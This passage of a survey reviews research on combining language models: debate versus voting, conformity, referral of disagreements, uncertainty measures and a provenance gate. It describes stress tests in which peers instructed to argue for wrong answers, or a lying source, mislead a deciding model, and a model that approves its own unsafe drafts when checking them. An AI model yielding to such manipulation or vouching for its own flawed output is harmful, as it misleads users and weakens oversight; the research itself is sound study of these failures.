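Research reports suit blending. The graders checked each report against about 39 criteria for accuracy, coverage, presentation and citations, so combining two reports that cite different sources can raise the score even if neither contains a mistake. A poem or a short factual answer offers less to combine, which may be one reason synthesis did so badly on the 42 tasks.

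LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports a test on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Fable 5 alone solved nine, while a fusion of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 solved 14. The fusion solved six tasks that Fable alone had missed and ran out of time on one that Fable had solved. Each method ran only once, so chance could explain the difference. The fusion cost $91.64, compared with $67.13 for Fable alone, but the cost per solved task fell from $7.46 to $6.55. The median response time rose from 6 to 30 seconds.

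The test did not include Fable fused with itself. The extra $24.51 would have paid for about seven more Fable attempts at its average cost per task. If a test suite could have identified the failed tasks, those attempts might have solved some of them without a second model.

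## Letting the models discuss their differences

In most of the ensembles described so far, only the aggregator reads the candidates. In a multi-agent debate, the models that wrote the candidates read each other's answers and reasoning, then revise their own. They may repeat this for several rounds, and a majority vote over the final answers usually decides the output. Mixture-of-Agents also passes answers between models, but one model writes the final output.

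### The first debates

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran debates between copies of ChatGPT. Each copy first answered alone. The program then added the other copies' responses to each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer.

In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly found 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. The other set up the wrong equation and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it used the correct count of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

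| | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, revised after self-criticism | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among three copies | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8% | 85.0% |

On GSM8K, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the debate's lead over the vote could be chance. Its lead on arithmetic is much larger, although the debate made at least twice as many model calls as the vote. Some debates reached the right answer after every copy had started with a wrong one, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues found that the copies tended to agree too easily. Prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

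*RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) uses three different models for the discussion, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt for the next round groups matching answers and lists their explanations and confidences. It also includes examples of human explanations that had corrected the other models' mistakes on earlier questions. The discussion stops when all three models agree, or after three rounds. A vote weighted by the models' adjusted confidences then decides the answer.

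On 100 questions from StrategyQA, the vote was right 74.3% of the time before any discussion, 77.0% after one round and 79.0% after two. A third round added nothing. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 79.0% |
| Three copies of ChatGPT instead of three models | 72.2% |
| No examples of convincing explanations | 74.5% |
| No grouping of matching answers | 76.7% |
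| No confidences, plain vote | 77.7% |

Mixing models therefore contributed most. But ChatGPT was the weakest of the three on this task by itself, so using three copies of it reduced the members' average quality as well as their diversity. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4, a stronger model. ReConcile scored 87.7% with GPT-4 in the group, while a debate among three copies of GPT-4 scored 83.7%. The difference is about four questions, and the copies did not have ReConcile's examples.

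### Why a debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting produces most of the gain that researchers credit to debate. In their mathematical model, each debater has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the debater adds 1 to an answer's weight for every response that supports it, including the debater's own.

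Let S be a debater's total weight, p the share on the right answer, and n the number of responses it reads. If the debaters it reads have the same average p, then np of those responses are right on average. The expected new share is

(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p.

Suppose a debater has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so p is 60%, and it reads five responses. If three are right, p becomes 9/15, which is still 60%. If all five are right, p rises to 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 40%. Individual debates drift up or down, but the average over many debates stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

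Discussion can make the final vote worse if it doesn't raise the models' average accuracy. Under Condorcet's theorem, if five models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If a debate brings all five to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is also right only 60% of the time. If every model instead adopted the initial majority's answer, individual accuracy would rise to 68%, but the final vote would be no more accurate than a vote taken before the debate.

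The proof assumes that debaters only count answers, so a wrong answer has as much influence as a right one, and the reasoning behind an answer has none. Supporters of debate dispute this assumption. In the case with three right responses and two wrong ones, suppose each right response adds 1.5 because its reasoning is more convincing. The share on the right answer then rises from 60% to 10.5/16.5, or 64%. Experiments are needed to show whether right answers are more persuasive.

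Choi and colleagues compared debates and votes among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over two rounds of debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. Du and colleagues had found a large advantage for debate on arithmetic, so the arithmetic result seems to depend on the model or the prompt. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the debate scored up to 84.2%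 on medical questions and the vote 82.4%.

They also tested a debate in which any copy that gave the right answer had to keep it. Average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, but applying this rule requires the answer key. Two practical substitutes, which used the majority's answer as a guide, reached about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

### Discussion compared with a second look

A model may change its answer simply because the program asks it again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the influence of other models. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 37% of their answers when they answered again alone.

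| | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Second look alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| With the others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| With their answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Discussion made individual copies more accurate, which Choi and colleagues' model does not predict. However, discussion did not improve the majority vote. Compared with a second look alone, full discussion corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

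A likely reason is that the copies moved mostly towards answers that already had support. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues had a copy read four other answers and controlled how many were right. One right answer among three wrong ones had little effect. The copy was then right 14.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% when all four were wrong. Its accuracy rose to 61.2% with two right answers and 89.2% with three. These results come from one round of discussion among copies of an older model, so groups of different models or longer debates could do better.

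### When each member knows something different

In the experiments above, all the models had the same information. Discussion should help more when each member knows something that the others don't. Social psychologists test this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are spread among the members.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know three advantages of flat A, and each also knows a different advantage of flat B. Each agent counts three advantages against one and prefers A, although together they know four advantages of B. If they voted immediately, they would all choose the wrong flat, and comparing their answers would not help because the answers don't differ. To choose correctly, each agent has to mention the advantage that only it knows, and the others have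 to take it seriously.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile test of the company's own models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and voted after a discussion. Across 400 runs per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

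A single agent with all the facts could therefore interpret them easily, and the groups lost accuracy because they failed to share or use them. According to Anthropic, human groups fail in a similar way. Their members discuss what everyone already knows, and either withhold their own facts or stop pressing them once a consensus forms. The test makes the shared facts misleading by design, so its failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary discussions. But the result is consistent with Kim's finding that an aggregator did better with the source documents than with other models' conclusions.

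Anthropic points out that a general increase in trust would help agents with hidden profiles but make them easier to deceive. In another of its tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

### What moves a model off a correct answer

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured how wrong peers influence a model that makes the final decision. The model read five answers with short justifications, some from peers instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. One or two such peers did little harm to most models' accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply once three of the five were wrong. With all five wrong, the accuracy of Google's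 Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also did much worse once most of its peers were wrong.

The prompt probably made these effects stronger, because it told the model to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers, and the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials on average.

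The wrong peers' ability mattered as well as their number. When Qwen2.5-7B made the decision, its accuracy fell further if the wrong peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. When the larger model made the decision, it was better able to resist peers that ran on the smaller one. The prompt did not name the peers' models, so the stronger models must have written more persuasive arguments.

Longer arguments were more persuasive too. Ko and colleagues extended a single wrong peer's justification from one sentence to three paragraphs and tested the effect on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The smaller Qwen model lost 3 to 4 points. The larger one lost about 10 points on questions whose text stated the answer, but almost none where the right answer was "unknown". Claims of expertise and a show of formal logic also lowered the larger model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but not the smaller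 one's.

Hao and colleagues tested persuasion with 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. They showed each model a wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible argument for it:

| Share adopting the wrong answer | Answer alone | With a plausible argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4% | 54.4% |

These rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate because of how the cases were chosen, but the argument had a strong effect on all three models. Showing a model its peers' reasoning can therefore spread errors as well as correct them.

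Group labels can affect conformity even when they carry no information. Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a "blue" or "green" group. Models adopted the wrong answer given by seven peers in 16.4% of trials when the peers were from their own group, but in only 4.2% when the peers were from the other group. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the language models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no clear difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally did not, conformity rose from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4% with one.

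### Keeping a correct minority in the discussion

*Minority Sentinel* (2026), a paper on when to overturn a majority, notes that debate can expose errors but can also silence the members who are right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that, across six datasets, a correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

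Their other figures are more favourable to debate. About a third of the groups that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer, while only 9% of those that began with a correct majority ended with a wrong one. But groups recovered in 20.7% of debates, and correct minorities can explain at most 5.8 percentage points of that. The remaining recoveries must have come from new evidence or from models reconsidering their answers, and Hao and colleagues' results suggest that some models would have changed their answers without any discussion.

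The simplest protection is to have each model answer alone first, and any debate described above that ends in a vote could keep those first answers. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a vote on the first answers beat a vote after two rounds of debate by about 3 points with both models. Reasoning before answering also helps, halving conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% in Soffer and colleagues' tests and removing most of the effect of group labels.

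Hiding the number of supporters is another easy precaution, but none of these experiments tested it. Indirect evidence suggests it might work. Hao and colleagues found that the number of peers behind each answer predicted harmful changes of answer better than the model's own confidence did. AgentAuditor addresses the same problem by training its judge not to simply follow the majority.

A debate could also require evidence before a model changes its answer. Pitre and colleagues did not test such a rule, but they found that letting the models retrieve documents reduced the share of debates on HotpotQA and MuSiQue that ended in a wrong answer from 74.6% to 36.4%. Part of that improvement must come from retrieving facts that none of the models knew, rather than from any change in how they discussed their answers.

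Hao and colleagues told the model copies that seemed most likely to adopt another's answer to think independently. This prevented some harmful changes but also some corrections, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When they used the answer key to give the instruction only to copies that had been right, accuracy rose by 14.6 points in the group at highest risk. The instruction therefore helps if a verifier can identify which copies are right. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for a verifier, because Pitre and colleagues found that models became more confident during debates even when they were wrong.

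A program can also control which answers each model receives. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small network to do this. Their system, DEAR, measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. The network uses these similarities to select whose responses each model receives in the next round, and a second network adjusts the models' sampling settings. Training rewards both networks when the final answer is right and leaves the language models unchanged.

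| Qwen3-8B | Four mathematics benchmarks | Four question-answering benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 73.7% |

DEAR used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, though more than twice as many as the vote. Removing the network that selects responses reduced accuracy most. The size of the gain is surprising, because the network receives only information about how similar the responses are, with no direct indication of which is right. Wu and colleagues trained the network for mathematics on GSM8K, where DEAR beat the vote by only 1 point, yet it led by 13 points on a harder version of the benchmark. Showing each model fewer responses without a trained network made little difference in Choi and colleagues' experiments, so DEAR's result needs confirmation by other researchers.

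When Pitre and colleagues enlarged groups from three agents to seven, the groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minorities more often, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly.

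## When to leave a disagreement unresolved

All the methods described so far end with an answer, even when the candidates conflict and nothing in them shows which is right. An ensemble can instead report the conflict to the user or refer the question to a person. Both options take people's time, so handing over a question is worthwhile only if the ensemble would have got it wrong.

### Answering only when the models agree

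The simplest rule is to answer when all the models agree and refer the question when they don't. The rule's coverage is the share of questions the ensemble answers itself, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently. All three are right on 512 questions and all three are wrong on 8. The ensemble answers these 520, where the models agree, and refers the other 480 to a person. Its coverage is 52%, and its error rate on the questions it answers is 8/520, or 1.5%. A majority vote on all 1,000 would get 104 wrong, including 96 of the referred questions, which the person can correct.

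Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, applied this rule to choosing papers for systematic reviews. They used three models on their own data and reanalysed the outputs of two earlier studies:

| Dataset | Abstracts | Coverage | Accuracy where all three agree | Majority vote, all abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
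| Bannach-Brown | 200 | 79% | 96% | 92% |
| Meijboom | 132 | 57% | 81% | 72% |
| Menon | 173 | 61% | 96% | 84% |
| Measles | 1,998 | 82% | 94% | 90% |
| New, labels agreed by several people | 471 | 85% | 99% | 95% |
| New, labelled by at least one person | 2,499 | 82% | 98% | 92% |

The two accuracy columns cover different abstracts. When all three models agree, the rule and the vote lead to the same decision, so the rule looks better only because it skips the disputed abstracts. Those are the right ones to skip, because in the largest dataset the vote was wrong on roughly a third of the 450 disputed abstracts, compared with about 2% of the rest.

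In the Menon figures, the three models rejected 15% of the relevant papers on which they agreed. If people reviewed only the disagreements, no one would have seen those papers. Hilkenmeier and colleagues therefore have people screen 10–20% of the abstracts first, and abandon the automation if the models do badly on that sample.

### Errors that the rule never refers

When all the models make the same mistake, they agree, and the rule accepts the wrong answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that half of each model's 200 errors fall on the same 100 questions and the rest are independent. The models now agree on 733 questions and are wrong on 101 of them. Coverage has risen from 52% to 73%, but the error rate among answered questions has risen from 1.5% to 13.8%. A vote would have been wrong on only 11% of the 267 referred questions, so people would be checking the group with the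 lower error rate.

With two possible answers, the error rate on answered questions is the all-wrong rate β divided by the coverage. High coverage is therefore not evidence that the rule is working.

Referring every disagreement can miss more errors than it catches, because models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models graded about 1,000 short answers. They disagreed on 155 and agreed on a wrong score for another 89. Averaging their scores produced 156 errors, including those 89, so referring every disagreement could have caught at most 67. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 models contradicted the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets, where independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item.

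Some of these labels may be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looks for faulty answer keys by finding questions where models unanimously contradict the key. On 134 of 1,500 questions about images, all the readable answers from three models chose the same option, which differed from the key. The audit sends such cases to people first, the opposite of the referral rule. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) queues cases for human review when two models disagree, but does not close a case because they agree.

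Repeated runs of one model can also agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B. On the MedQA benchmark, all eight agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

ProbeGuard tests a unanimous answer by searching for documents that support other answers and asking the model again. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3–5.5% of those where it had been right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents changed nothing, so the evidence matters, but most of the wrong answers did not change even with it.

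ProbeGuard also compares the reasons behind the eight answers, then uses graded questions to set a cut-off for answering that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. With extra graded questions and a limit of 10%, it could answer only 22% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong. With a limit of 15%, it could answer 89%, but this is a weak result because answering every unanimous question would have given an error rate of 13.4%.

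### Why larger groups disagree more

A larger ensemble refers more questions even if its members share no errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show this under the assumptions of the jury theorem. Let each of K advisers be right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. They are unanimous if all are right, which has probability pᴷ, or if all are wrong, which has probability qᴷ. Therefore

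probability of any dissent = 1 − pᴷ − qᴷ.

Both powers shrink towards zero as K grows, so dissent becomes nearly certain unless the advisers are perfect. Sasahara and colleagues mostly use a stricter definition, "visible dissent", which requires at least two advisers on each side. To obtain its probability, subtract the cases with exactly one dissenter as well:

probability of visible dissent = 1 − pᴷ − qᴷ − Kpᴷ⁻¹q − Kpqᴷ⁻¹.

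With three advisers this is zero, because they can't split two against two.

| Accuracy of each adviser | Advisers | Any dissent | Visible dissent | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 63% | 0% | 78% |
| 70% | 5 | 83% | 44% | 84% |
| 70% | 9 | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 3 | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| 80% | 5 | 67% | 26% | 94% |
| 80% | 9 | 87% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 3 | 27% | 0% | 97% |
| 90% | 5 | 41% | 8% | 99% |
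| 90% | 9 | 61% | 23% | 99.9% |

If nine advisers are each 90% accurate, their majority is wrong on about one question in a thousand, but a rule that requires unanimity would refer 61% of the questions for review. Similarly, in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether answers were correct and were unanimous on only 27.8% of the conversations. Their majority verdict matched human judges on 99.1% of the unanimous conversations and 94.8% of the rest. Referring every split would have meant reviewing 72% of the conversations to find errors in about one in twenty of those reviewed.

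As a group grows, dissent and a correct majority both approach certainty, but dissent approaches it faster when individual accuracy is below 0.8. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, then in a large group the chance of unanimity shrinks roughly like pᴷ and the chance of a wrong majority like (2√(pq))ᴷ. The two rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), which means p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. For visible dissent, this first happens with 14 advisers at an accuracy of 0.7 and with six at 0.6, and it never happens at 0.8 or above.

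The margin of a vote is a better guide than the boundary to when to distrust it, since a group can be split and still be right. If *a* advisers give one answer and *b* give the other, the odds that the larger side is right are (p/q)ᵃ⁻ᵇ, where p is each adviser's accuracy and q is 1 − p. At an accuracy of 70%, the larger side of an eight-to-six split is right 84% of the time, and a nine-to-six majority is exactly as reliable as three to nil. A large ensemble should therefore refer questions with a small margin and tolerate a few dissenters.

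*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested such thresholds with repeated runs of one model. When the model extracted the severity of a heart-valve leak from 500 clinical notes, stricter thresholds raised accuracy among the answered cases from 70% to 93%. On arithmetic with several operations, accuracy rose only from 48% to 65%, so many wrong answers had strong support.

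The formulas assume that models make errors independently, but shared errors make dissent less common and unanimous wrong answers more common. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers with 70% accuracy and strongly correlated errors. Visible dissent fell from 95% to 63%, while unanimous wrong answers rose from one question in 20 million to one in 66. Less dissent than the formula predicts can therefore be a warning that the models share errors, although easy questions also reduce dissent.

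### Disagreement compared with a model's own confidence

A single model's uncertainty can also be measured, for instance by checking whether its answer changes when it is asked again. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), error rates were typically 40–70% when one model's reasoning paths agreed little and below 15% when they all agreed. Using several models is worthwhile only if their disagreement predicts errors better than disagreement within a single model does.

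Researchers compare uncertainty signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using ten samples. The first took ten from a single model and measured how much they differed in meaning. The second took two from each of five similar-sized models and measured how far the first model's answers were from the whole group's. On average, the second predicted errors better on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o's answers and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is still close to guessing.

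Using several models instead of one had a smaller effect on accuracy. When the system declined the most doubtful 20% of questions, its accuracy on the remaining HotpotQA questions was 69.2% with several models and 66.2% with one. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the single model's signal gave higher accuracy, 75.0% compared with 73.0%.

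The distance between models partly reflects the first model's own inconsistency. When Hamidieh and colleagues subtracted that part, the remaining distance was a worse guide than the model's own consistency on most tasks. The remaining distance helped most when the model kept repeating one answer, because its consistency then gives no sign of a possible error.

A method that takes less compute has a second model read the first model's answer, without writing its own, and measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, report an average AUROC of 0.73 for this method on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage on MMLU did not depend on the second model being more accurate. But when Llama-3-8B answered TriviaQA questions and Qwen2.5-7B read the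 answers, Llama's own uncertainty had the higher AUROC, 0.89 compared with 0.77.

The second model has to be substantially different from the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared an 8-bit copy of a small model with a copy stored at lower numerical precision. Their disagreement had an AUROC of 0.684, almost the same as the 0.682 for the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty.

All these experiments used small or older models. The results suggest that disagreement between models adds some information on questions with one right answer, but not enough to replace checking answers against a source.

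### When the disagreement is about values

Some disagreements arise even though nobody has made an error. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* that moderators who disagree about an offensive post may understand it in the same way but weigh harm and free expression differently. If agents with different outlooks vote on such a post, the result depends on how many agents the designer gave each outlook. Adding a second agent that focuses on harm could change the decision without adding any evidence.

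One proposal is to compare the agents' reasoning as well as their decisions. If agents reason differently and disagree, they may have interpreted the post differently, so the system should look for more context. If they reason alike and still disagree, the conflict is more likely to be about values, so the system should pass it to a person.

To test this, Wawer and Chudziak gave one model five prompts with different outlooks and had it judge 600 posts from a hate-speech dataset that records how human annotators disagreed:

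| Agents' reasoning and decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasoning, agreement | 118 | 0.35 | Accept and keep the explanations |
| Similar reasoning, agreement | 24 | 0.64 | Accept |
| Different reasoning, disagreement | 382 | 0.75 | Seek context |
| Similar reasoning, disagreement | 76 | 0.78 | Pass to a person |

People disagreed more about the posts that divided the agents, which supports treating the agents' disagreement as information. The finer distinction has little support, because the last two rows differ by only 0.03 and people can disagree because of unclear wording as well as values. People also disagreed a good deal about the 24 posts that the system would accept most readily. When the system flagged posts as contested among people, it was right only 40% of the time.

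One objection to leaving a disagreement unresolved is that somebody often has to decide anyway. A post must either stay up or come down, and it stays up while the question is open. The default actions would settle only 142 of the 600 posts automatically, although Wawer and Chudziak chose the sample to cover different levels of human disagreement, so ordinary posts might need fewer referrals. They partly accept the objection, and their rules let the system adopt the leading decision and explain it where the risk is low and human review is expensive.

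Passing the case to a person gives the decision to someone who can be held accountable for it, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because that person also has values. A system that must decide at once can still record the disagreement and the reasons on each side. Sasahara and colleagues say their advice on reconciling answers applies only to questions that have a right answer. They also recommend keeping a minority's warning of serious risk visible even when the system reports a single answer.

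### The Active Provenance Gate

To stop a merged answer from hiding a conflict, *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* introduces the Active Provenance Gate, which publishes a merged answer only if its claims can be traced to the record of the debate:

1. The software collects the debate transcript, the agents' private notes and the documents they retrieved.
2. A cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes a merged answer.
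3. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks whether the record supports each sentence. The share of supported sentences is the answer's provenance fidelity.
4. If the share is at least 0.95, the system publishes the answer. Otherwise the first model revises the unsupported sentences, within a limit of three attempts.
5. If the answer still fails, the system publishes a divergence report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

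At this threshold, an answer of 20 sentences may contain one unsupported sentence, and a shorter answer none.

The test used 90 simulated debates in which a crisis committee divided a fixed budget:

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the first draft | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Fidelity after revision | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Runs ending in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

Revision more than doubled the share of supported sentences, but most runs still ended without a merged answer, even when the conflict was mild. A user who needed a budget would have received a list of disagreements instead. The instructions made this outcome more likely because they pushed the first model towards consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. Letting it report a conflict in its first draft might have achieved much of the benefit without the gate, but the experiments didn't test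 this.

The choice of checker mattered a lot. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own drafts, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average fidelity of 0.30. No human annotators checked these scores, so they depend on the stronger model's judgement. The gate also tests only whether the transcript supports a claim, so it lets through a falsehood that every agent repeats.

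In a study with 33 people, two thirds found the ordinary merged answer more fluent than the divergence report. But for a debate that ended in deadlock, participants trusted the divergence report more, rating it 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the merged answer. In a scenario about sharing energy, they trusted the two about equally.

Readers can trust a report and still make poor decisions with it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each 70% accurate. Three advisers made people more accurate than one did, but five added no further improvement. People relied too much on advisers that agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. A divergence report that lists every conflict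 could also confuse readers, so it should direct them to the few points that would change their decision.
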